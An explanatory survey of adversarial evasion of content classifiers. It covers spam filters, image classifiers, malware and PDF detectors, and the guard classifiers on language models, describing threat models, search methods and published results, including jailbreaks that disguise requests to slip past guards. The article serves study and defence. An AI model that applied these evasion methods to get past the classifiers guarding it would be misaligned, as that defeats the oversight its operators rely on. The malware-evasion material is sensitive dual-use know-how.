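# Adversarial evasion of the content classifiers that guard language models

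## What is a content classifier, and what counts as evading it?

A content classifier is a model trained to detect whether an input belongs to a forbidden class. Familiar examples are spam filters, which check emails, and malware detectors, which check program files. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now often add a classifier as a guard. It checks users' requests or the language model's answers and stops the exchange when it detects forbidden material. Language models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer anyway.

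Guard classifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. Evasion means changing a forbidden input so that the classifier allows it but it keeps its forbidden function or meaning. Research on evasion began to grow quickly two decades ago with work on spam filters, and much of the evidence still comes from spam, malware and image classifiers rather than from the guards on language models.

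### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They described each message by almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a particular word. Training gave every feature a weight, positive if the feature suggests spam and negative if it suggests a legitimate message. The filter scores a new message by adding up the weights of the features it contains.

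If x is the list of features (one for present, zero for absent), w the list of weights and T the threshold, the filter blocks the message when w · x > T. For example, an invented filter with a threshold of 4 might give "winner" a weight of 3, "free" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −4. It would block a message containing "winner" and "free", which scores 5, but allow one containing "free" and "meeting", which scores −2.

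Neural networks compute their scores in a far more complicated way, but the last step is usually the same. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write that a classifier typically gets its label by comparing a continuous function of the input with a cut-off. The classifier therefore produces both a score and a decision, and the decision carries much less information. Inputs that score 4.1 and 40 are both "blocked", though the first only just exceeded the cut-off.

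Where to put the threshold depends on which mistakes the operator would rather accept. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives a spam filter 1 point for each correct decision and deducts 1 for each missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. To maximize its expected score, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1, 50.5 to 1 or 500.5 to 1, respectively. In a test on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones at the lowest penalty. At the highest, it missed 165 and blocked 1. Whether letting through 71 more spam messages is worth saving one legitimate message depends on how important that message is.

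Builders of guard classifiers tend to decide first how many refusals they will tolerate, then set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Using the same refusal rate also makes comparisons fairer, since any classifier can catch more harm if it is allowed to block more of everything.

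### Where a guard classifier sits

A content classifier can check the prompt before the language model generates anything. Blocking a request at this point saves the most computation, but the classifier has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer will do harm. It can instead check the finished answer, which gives it the full text to judge but means the user sees nothing until the answer is complete. Or it can check the answer while the model is generating it and cut it off partway through.

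Systems combine these positions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's earlier guard, put one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer during generation. The newer guard from Cunningham and colleagues is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated, because some answers look harmless without the question. A classifier that reads during generation computes a new score as each stretch of text arrives, and one score above the threshold ends the answer, so a long, innocent answer gives it many chances to stop it by mistake.

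### Errors when harm is rare

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden input that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. People easily misread it as the share of blocked inputs that are harmless, which can be a very different number.

Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.05%. Ten million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, so only 95 of its roughly 5,095 alarms are real, or about one in 54. Harmful exchanges are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than catches. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier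 at the same threshold would make 9,500 catches and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be real.

The 1 in 100,000 and the 95% are assumptions made for the arithmetic, but the 0.05% matches a real measurement. Cunningham and colleagues ran their guard in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This is not strictly a false positive rate, since some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, but the two rates are almost equal when harm is as rare as in the example.

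Small differences in this rate affect many people. In its announcement of the earlier guard, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and the rise was not statistically significant. If the true increase were 0.38 points, though, ten million exchanges would produce 38,000 extra refusals instead of 5,000. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more harm also raises this rate.

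Another problem is that the 95%, like any such figure, describes a particular collection of harmful inputs, and it holds in use only if the harmful inputs that arrive resemble that collection. Dalvi and colleagues objected to this assumption in 2004. They pointed out that standard methods treat the process that generates the data as independent of the classifier, whereas a spammer writes the next message with the filter in mind. An attacker likewise looks for the harmful inputs that the classifier misses.

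### The two conditions of evasion

An input evades a classifier if the classifier passes it and it still does or means what the classifier is supposed to block. Anyone with access to the classifier can check the first condition by submitting the input. The second is harder to check and easier to forget. A spam message with its sales pitch deleted, or a virus with its harmful code removed, will very likely get through a filter, but this isn't evasion, because the filter is right to pass a harmless input.

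Researchers have built this condition into their mathematics in different ways. Dalvi and colleagues charged the attacker for every change and let the attacker give up once the changes cost more than success was worth, since a spammer gains nothing from an email that no longer sells. Lowd and Meek started from the attacker's ideal message and measured how far any other message departs from it. If xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ the cost of altering feature i, the cost of a message x is

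a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

and the attacker's problem is to find the cheapest message that the filter passes. Biggio and colleagues turned this around and gave the attacker a fixed budget. With g for the score, x⁰ for the original input and d for a measure of distance, the attacker looks for the x that makes g(x) as low as possible while d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. They had a reason for asking for the lowest score and not merely a passing one: the defender can undo a bare pass by nudging the threshold.

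All of these use the amount of change as a rough proxy for the loss of function. It is rough because one altered word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Programs break even more easily. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), lists preserving the malicious function among the constraints on anyone who modifies malware. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks that methods from domains such as images, where every value can shift a little, tend to produce impossible objects when applied unchanged to network traffic. A study that changes the features representing a file, without checking that a working file could have them, has therefore met only the first condition.

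For language models, the forbidden function is a harmful answer that someone could use, and some answers are more useful than others. Cunningham and colleagues graded answers against a list of criteria and counted one as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The threshold of one half is a convention, but some threshold is necessary. They also measured how much disguising a request and its answer reduces the model's accuracy. Two jailbreaks that hid both lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. So an attacker who gets past a guard may get a worse answer. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

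### What the attacker knows

At one extreme, called a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its features and all its weights, and can calculate how any change will affect the score before submitting anything. Biggio and Roli recommend it as a worst case because it puts an upper bound on the damage to expect.

Other attackers can only send queries and observe the classifier's output. If the output includes a score, the attacker can tell that a change helped even while the input remains blocked. NIST calls these attacks score-based. If the output is only a yes or no, most changes have no visible effect, and the attacks are decision-based. An operator can hide the score, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to find an input that evades the classifier.

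An attacker may also have no access to the target, only to a similar model, perhaps one trained for the purpose. The attacker then finds inputs that evade this substitute and hopes they transfer, meaning that they evade the target too. Some papers describe their attackers as having zero knowledge, but Biggio and Roli think this is imprecise, because even these attackers know something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and can infer a good deal about its training data from that. The attacker also needs some idea of what kind of features the detector uses in order to know what to change.

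Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a study should grant the attacker. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers have been far too generous to attackers. Their main example is a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have the full detection model and possibly the complete access log. The attack achieved its two aims 77% and 100% of the time with the complete log, and 70% and 25% of the time with part of it. The attacker seems unlikely to have even the partial log, since a physician sees perhaps 140 patients in a week and the log records over 82,000 accesses. Eykholt and colleagues add that anyone with that much access could bypass the detector altogether.

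This is a fair complaint about attacks presented as realistic. It is a weaker objection to worst-case testing, which tests what a classifier can withstand if its secrets get out, and NIST defends white-box analysis on those grounds. Real attackers may use cruder methods than either camp assumes. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive ones, whose creators had used simple image edits and no mathematical optimisation.

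### The early history

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to work on spam in 2004. Many papers date it to the discovery, around 2013, that neural networks misjudge slightly altered images, but Biggio and Roli call this later date the primary misconception about the field.

That year, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game. The filter moves first, the spammer adapts, the filter adapts in turn, and each side knows the other's methods and what it stands to lose. When the simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to a message, the filter that had missed 94 of 481 spams missed all 481. A second filter, which predicted the spammer's changes and corrected for them, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but this result depended on predicting the spammer's strategy exactly. When the researchers ran the game for more rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that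 helped the spammer in one round stopped helping in the next and later became useful again.

Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the filter, and asked how much one could learn by sending messages to a test account and noting which ones the filter blocked. For a filter that adds up weighted yes-or-no features, finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows. But the spammer doesn't need to know this to evade the filter. If every change counts equally, the spammer can find a passing message that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

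The experimental results were better than the guarantee. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. But the runs took many queries, with medians between about 9,000 and 261,000 depending on the filter and the vocabulary. These figures exclude runs that failed to start, which made up 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other.

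Both of these studies concerned filters that add up weights. Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input, by following the slope of the score downhill. They tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files, set to a false positive rate of 0.5%. A detector with a simple weighted score missed nearly every malicious file after five to ten changes. Attackers who had only a substitute detector, trained on 100 files labelled by the target, did almost as well. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. This was because their scores are almost flat far from the threshold, which left the search with no slope to follow. A search that also made the malicious files resemble legitimate ones evaded the networks far more often.

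Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently reached a similar method for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and introduced the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried on every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see alteration that changed the network's answer. Accuracy on handwritten digits was still 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but much fainter alterations chosen to cause errors reduced it to zero.

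They also found that such images often fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on entirely different examples. Among six small digit classifiers, a second classifier got between 2% and 87% of the altered images wrong, depending on the pair. An attacker who has only a similar model therefore has a real chance of fooling the target, but cannot easily tell in advance how large that chance is.

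## How does an automated search find an input that a classifier misses?

An automated search tries altered versions of a forbidden input until one of them passes. Write x⁰ for the original input, A(x⁰) for the altered versions that keep its function or meaning, s(x) for the score and T for the threshold. The search then has to find

an x in A(x⁰) with s(x) ≤ T

and it usually has a limited number of queries to do so. Most searches treat this as a minimisation problem: they push s(x) as low as they can within A(x⁰) and stop at the first input that passes. The score makes this possible, because the search can keep any alteration that lowers it and build on that.

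Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, none of them forbidden. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) gives the usual substitute for the score, which is the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. The classifier makes an error when the correct class scores lower, so that the margin is below zero. For A(x⁰), researchers take every image within a fixed distance of the original, assuming that people would still see the same thing. Checking that an altered image has kept its meaning therefore takes almost no work. Programs and sentences have no equally easy check, so success on images is weaker evidence that a method will work on them.

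A search can't feasibly try every alteration, even for a tiny picture. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each can only go up or down by one fixed amount, the number of possible alterations has 925 digits. A search therefore needs a way to choose which alterations to try first. It may still fail, but that doesn't prove that A(x⁰) contains no evading input.

### Why small changes can be enough

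Take a classifier that adds up weighted features, like the spam filters described earlier, but let the features be numbers that can shift slightly, such as the brightness of a pixel. Shift each of the d features by e, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each feature shifts by e = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 with 10 features and by 1.0 with 1,000. Each feature moves by the same amount in both cases, but every shift lowers the score, so the total drop grows with the number of features.

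This argument, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), also explains why random noise has so little effect. Random shifts mostly cancel out. With 1,000 features and the same weights, shifting each feature up or down by a coin toss typically moves the score by about 0.03, a thirtieth as much as the chosen shifts do. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues found with noisy digits.

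Goodfellow and colleagues tried the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s and normally got 1.6% of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black, in the direction given by the weights, it got 99% wrong. That is not a small change, though people can still read the digits. A much larger network changed its answer on one photograph after a shift of about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

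Evasion also requires the input's true class to stay the same, which a large change in score doesn't guarantee. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) analyzes the case where the true class itself follows a linear rule. An input can be altered to fool the classifier if it lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. The classifier can still be fooled when it doesn't, if the two rules weight the features very differently, because some changes then shift the classifier's score a lot while barely moving the input toward the true boundary.

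It is much less clear whether the argument also explains the errors of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers deliberately build networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a given line. The original image and its altered version did not lie in the same linear region, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The argument still holds for linear classifiers, but it can't fully explain the errors of neural networks.

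### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. For them a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

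E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the right label on ordinary inputs, but a small change to the input can make it unreliable. Ears are a fairly robust sign of a cat. A faint pattern in the pixels might predict "cat" just as well in ordinary photos, but an attacker could erase or reverse it without anyone noticing. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears over the pattern.

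Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each training photo slightly so that a standard network mistook it for another class, then relabelled the photo as that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all photos of a given class the same wrong label, so the features a person can see misled the network. It still got 43.7% right. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

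This also helps explain why evading inputs transfer from one classifier to another. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an alteration that reverses those patterns will fool both.

Critics mostly dispute how much the account covers. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label result could come from traces of robust features that the alterations had added. This objection has little force against the harsher version, where robust features point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful more broadly, since a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images.

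Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built evading images that carry almost no such information. The search looked for images that would fool one network but none of ten similar ones. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images from an ordinary search fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Networks trained on the new images learned almost nothing about the real classes. Nakkiran also gave a toy case with no fragile patterns in the data, in which a network must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand very large changes to the images, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by tiny ones.

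Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that fragile features exist and that fixing bugs will not remove them, not that such features cause every error. This seems right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of error is by training four more copies of a network from different random starts and checking whether an alteration also shifted the copies' answers. If the answers moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the error was probably specific to the original network. Among successful evasions on CIFAR-10, 64.3% fell below that threshold when the search could move each pixel value by 1 step out of 255. The share dropped to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8.

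A defender who retrains the same kind of classifier from a new random start should get rid of most of the quirks, since they barely transfer even to a near-identical network. But the new classifier would relearn the fragile features from the data.

Newer research examines how networks store these features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, this overlap was enough to make evasion possible, and it predicted the shape of the alterations a search found. The rate at which alterations transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues present overlap as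 a sufficient but not a necessary cause. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects overlap to the fragile features using a toy network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. When trained partly on altered inputs, the network dropped exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had made faint. Nobody has yet shown the same in a full-sized network, and Elimadi calls the origin of these errors an open area of research.

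### Following the slope, or guessing and checking

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how the score changes with each input value, then adjust the input to lower the score, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. These rates of change make up the gradient, which a computer can calculate efficiently all at once. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, shifting every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increased the error, and one digit-recognition network then misclassified 89.4% of the images. Later methods take many smaller steps and move the input back into A(x⁰) whenever it leaves that set.

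An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate the slopes by making small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes. Changing one value at a time takes thousands of queries per step, even for a small photo, so practical methods change many values at once in random directions or reuse information from earlier steps.

A search that follows the gradient can also miss a classifier's blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes image classifiers trained with reinforcement learning instead of the standard method. Following the gradient on these classifiers produced weak alterations, and every classifier tested kept more than 40% accuracy on them. But alterations made on ordinary classifiers cut the accuracy of a classifier trained with reinforcement learning to 8.29%, so it had many blind spots that its own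 gradient didn't lead to.

Random search proposes a change to the input, keeps it if the score improves and otherwise discards it, so it needs no gradients. *Square Attack* (2019), the standard example on images, proposes changes to square patches and needed far fewer queries than the methods it was compared with. The method is little more than trial and error, and its success shows how much the choice of proposals matters, since image networks handle square patches badly.

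Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It drops the worst, then combines and mutates the rest to make the next generation. This helps when two candidates each contain part of a solution, though testing every candidate requires queries.

All of these searches normally start from scratch on each new input, so they keep no record of which changes worked on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can retain that information.

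### Search as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions pay off. The state is the information it has when it acts, such as the current version of the input and the number of queries left. An action is one of the changes it can make. After each action it receives a reward, a number that might be the drop in the score, or 1 if the input passes and 0 if it doesn't. The policy is the rule for choosing: it gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, so that the total is

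r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Adding up rewards in this way lets an agent learn to make a change that doesn't help immediately but prepares for a later one that does.

For the invented spam filter from the previous section, the state is the current message, an action adds a word, and the reward is the drop in score. A message with "winner" and "free" scores 5, just above the threshold of 4. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1, so the agent earns a reward of 4 and the message passes. After a few such episodes, the policy is more likely to choose that word, so the agent can add it to a new message straight away, while a random search would have to find it again.

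*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) uses an unusually simple form of reinforcement learning to attack image classifiers. The state is the image, and the action is a complete alteration of it. The reward compares the probability of the most likely wrong class with that of the right one. Each episode lasts a single step, and the state never changes. The method trains a new agent for every image and discards it afterwards, so no experience carries over. It does keep the critic, a small network that learns to predict the reward of an alteration. The agent can improve its policy many times against the critic's predictions before it queries the real classifier again.

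Their results against random search are mixed. On CIFAR-10 both methods fooled the classifier on every image, and the new one needed 107 queries on average where Square Attack needed 147. On larger photos from the ImageNet collection, the outcome depended on the network:

| Classifier | Method | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Square Attack | 147 | 67 |
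| | Krone and colleagues | 107 | 50 |
| ImageNet, convolutional network | Square Attack | 221 | 31 |
| | Krone and colleagues | 239 | 66 |
| ImageNet, transformer | Square Attack | 204 | 102 |
| | Krone and colleagues | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack starts from a pattern that suits convolutional networks, an older design, and often succeeds against them almost immediately. But the new method was ahead on the 5% of images that were hardest for each method, averaging 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779. Learning from feedback helps more on hard inputs than on easy ones, where a good initial guess is often enough.

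### What a learned policy adds, and what it costs

A policy that persists from one input to the next can learn from past attacks, as the spam example suggests. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) built an agent that attacks image classifiers and uses its past attacks to make later ones more effective and efficient. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this experience contributes.

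Their search receives only the classifier's answer, without a score. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, then restores as many of the original pixel values as it can while the error persists. The agent chooses which of seven restoration rules to apply next, rather than choosing individual pixels, based on a summary of the search's progress. The rules mean the same thing for every image, so what the agent learns on one can apply to another.

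Zhou and colleagues let the agent practise on 40 images, froze it, and tested it on 20 new ones. The median number of values still altered at the end was 23 out of 3,072 with practice, compared with 165 without it, and the number fell for all 20 images. In a separate test on 100 images, the median was 24.5 for an agent that kept its experience and 122.5 for one that started afresh on each image.

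So experience did carry over. But always applying one particular rule, without learning, gave a median of 25.5 in the same test, which was not statistically significantly different from the learned policy's result. The agent may mostly have learned which rule was best. That is still useful when the best rule isn't known in advance, but comparing the trained agent with an untrained one exaggerates the benefit of learning. Studies that claim a benefit from reinforcement learning need a good fixed rule as a baseline.

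Practice also uses queries. Each image in this experiment had a limit of 2,000, so practising on 40 images could take 80,000 queries before the real attack began. If training takes N queries and then saves k on each input, the attacker makes up for the training after N/k inputs. An agent that saved 100 queries per image would need 800 images to make up for 80,000. A learned policy therefore suits an attacker with many inputs and one stable target.

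Training can also fail because the agent is rewarded too rarely to learn, a problem called sparse reward. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for an input that passes, and that an untrained agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. It will need 10,000 attempts on average to get its first reward, and until then it can't tell which actions are better. A score helps because the agent can be rewarded for getting closer to passing.

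The way the reward uses the score also affects how many queries the search needs. Krone and colleagues took the logarithm of the probabilities, which magnifies changes when a probability is close to zero. If the probability of a wrong class rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the plain difference is only 0.0009, but the logarithm rises by 2.3, as much as it would for a rise from 0.1 to 1. In a test on 200 images, taking the logarithm reduced the average number of queries from 579 to 107, a bigger gain than the method's whole advantage over Square Attack.

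This remedy doesn't work if the operator hides the score, as *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) points out about an earlier attack that learned from confidence values. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from an image that already fooled the classifier and restoring the original values in batches. Each batch that left the image misclassified earned a reward. Such a starting point is easy to find for images, because any picture of another class will do. It is much harder to find for a program that must keep running or a message that must keep its meaning.

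## What have studies of malware detectors found?

Malware is harmful software, such as a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands a ransom. Antivirus products used to recognise it mainly by signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extracted from known samples. New malware now appears too quickly for analysts to keep up. *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 450,000 new samples a day. Vendors have therefore added learned classifiers, which can recognise malware that no analyst has seen.

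Malware is a good test case for evasion because criminals have a reason to get past malware detectors, and an altered file is no use to them unless it still works, which researchers can check by running it. But the field is small compared with research on images. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) counted more than 1,400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences since 2014, of which only about 42 concerned malware.

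Nearly all the studies attack static detectors, which classify a file without running it. Dynamic detectors run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no harm, and monitor its behavior.

### Changing features and changing files

A detector represents a file as a list of features, and the list is much easier to change than the file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out how a file z is related to its features φ(z). An attacker who works only on features looks for a change δ that makes φ(z) + δ score below the detector's threshold. But the attacker usually can't invert φ to turn the changed features back into a file, because many files can share the same features and some lists of features belong to no working file.

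The attacker therefore has to make some change T to the file itself, and what the detector sees is

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

Here η stands for side effects, the extra features that change because the file has to keep working. For example, new code may need other code to support it, and the detector may count that too. Suppose a file scores 5, the threshold is 4 and the planned change lowers the score by 2. Without side effects, the file would score 3 and pass. If side effects add 1.5, it scores 4.5 and the detector blocks it. Side effects can also help the attacker, but they are hard to predict because the same addition may cause different side effects in different files.

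Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evading file can exist only if an evading list of features exists. An evading list of features guarantees an evading file only if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount. Attackers can do this with the pixels in an image but rarely with the features of a program. Work on features alone can therefore rule out an attack in principle, but it can't show that one would succeed.

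"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four things that a study should specify: which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour must survive, whether the result would look normal to a human analyst, and whether the changes would survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Researchers have to test whether the behaviour survives, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing.

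One experiment used about 170,000 Android apps to test attacks on DREBIN, a malware detector that adds up weighted features. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. They only added material to the malicious apps, to preserve their original behaviour, and ran the altered apps on a simulated phone. Every altered app that their tool managed to build evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version designed to make the attacker change more features. Even before any attack, the hardened version detected fewer of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, catching 4,108 compared with 5,330 for the original.

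The 100% figure excludes apps on which the tool crashed, and starting an app on a simulated phone doesn't test all of its functions. With those reservations, the result shows that the need to keep the app working didn't protect this detector from an attacker with full knowledge of it.

### Evolutionary search on PDF detectors

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) gave the attacker only the detector's score and a rough idea of what kind of features it used. Their evolutionary search made random changes to a malicious PDF and dropped any version that stopped working.

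The researchers chose two detectors that had done extremely well in ordinary tests. One was an open-source copy of PDFrate, which takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees. The other was Hidost, whose designers had built it to resist evasion. In the designers' own test, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

Xu and colleagues checked that a changed file still worked by opening it in a sandbox with a vulnerable PDF reader and comparing its network activity with the original's. They could therefore use only files that showed network activity in the sandbox, which were 1,414 of the 10,980 malicious PDFs they started with. Repacking the files and removing duplicates left 1,384. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these, but Hidost detected only 502, missing almost two-thirds of them before any attack. The test set was the 500 files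 that both detectors caught.

For each detector, the search found versions of all 500 files that evaded detection and still worked. On one desktop computer, it averaged 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost, with most of that time spent running the sandbox. The search also saved sequences of changes that had worked or looked promising and tried them on later files, which gave it some of the ability to learn from earlier attempts that reinforcement learning is supposed to provide. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later achieved 100% evasion against the same two detectors using only their yes-or-no answers.

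Xu and colleagues blamed the detectors' features. The malicious files in the training data had been carelessly made and lacked things that ordinary documents contain. Both detectors had learned to rely on such differences, which are unrelated to the harm a file does. These features resemble the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues found in images, except that a person can see many of them. Most of the versions that evaded Hidost both added and removed things, although its designers had assumed that an attacker could safely add things to a file but not remove them. Another 761 of the 2,859 only added things, which Hidost was supposed to withstand.

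Versions modified to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but versions modified to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. The search against Hidost had to alter the file's structure, which also changed the features PDFrate uses.

### Reinforcement learning on Windows files

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) was the first reinforcement learning study on Windows programs (PE is the Windows program format). Its target was a detector made of decision trees and trained on 100,000 files. At the threshold used, the detector caught about 90% of malware, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The agent saw only whether the detector flagged a file. It could make up to ten changes to each file, and it had 50,000 changes in total to learn from.

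Anderson and colleagues trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware, and set aside 200 files from each collection for testing. They also tried choosing the changes at random:

| Malware collection | Trained agent | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each test used at most 200 files, so the largest gap is about six files, which chance could easily produce. The study therefore showed that altered files could evade the detector, but gave little evidence that the agent had learned anything useful. Random changes also did at least as well against VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed malware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16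 after random ones.

When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evading files, only eight worked. They had assumed that their changes, by design, would not break the files, but some malware deliberately violates the rules of the file format, and a tool built for well-formed files can damage it.

Song and colleagues thought that earlier work had made the learning problem too hard. An agent that plans a sequence of changes has to consider a huge number of combinations, and when it succeeds it gives credit to every change it made, including the useless ones. Song and colleagues removed changes one at a time from successful sequences to see whether the file still evaded the detector. Usually only one or two changes mattered, and most changes had the same effect in any order.

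They therefore treated the task as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The player has to divide a limited number of tries between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Here, each possible change is a machine. The program tallies each change's successes and failures but doesn't plan ahead, and it credits a success only to the changes that proved necessary.

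In a test on 5,000 malicious files, with detectors that returned yes-or-no answers, Song and colleagues' bandit evaded a neural network called MalConv 97.7% of the time and a decision-tree detector called EMBER 74.4% of the time. A rival evolutionary method reached 63.6% and 50.0%. Anderson's toolkit did worst, and training the agent again made almost no difference. To check whether the gain came from a better set of changes, Song and colleagues gave other methods the same set. The bandit still beat random choice by a wide margin, while a method that planned sequences barely beat random choice.

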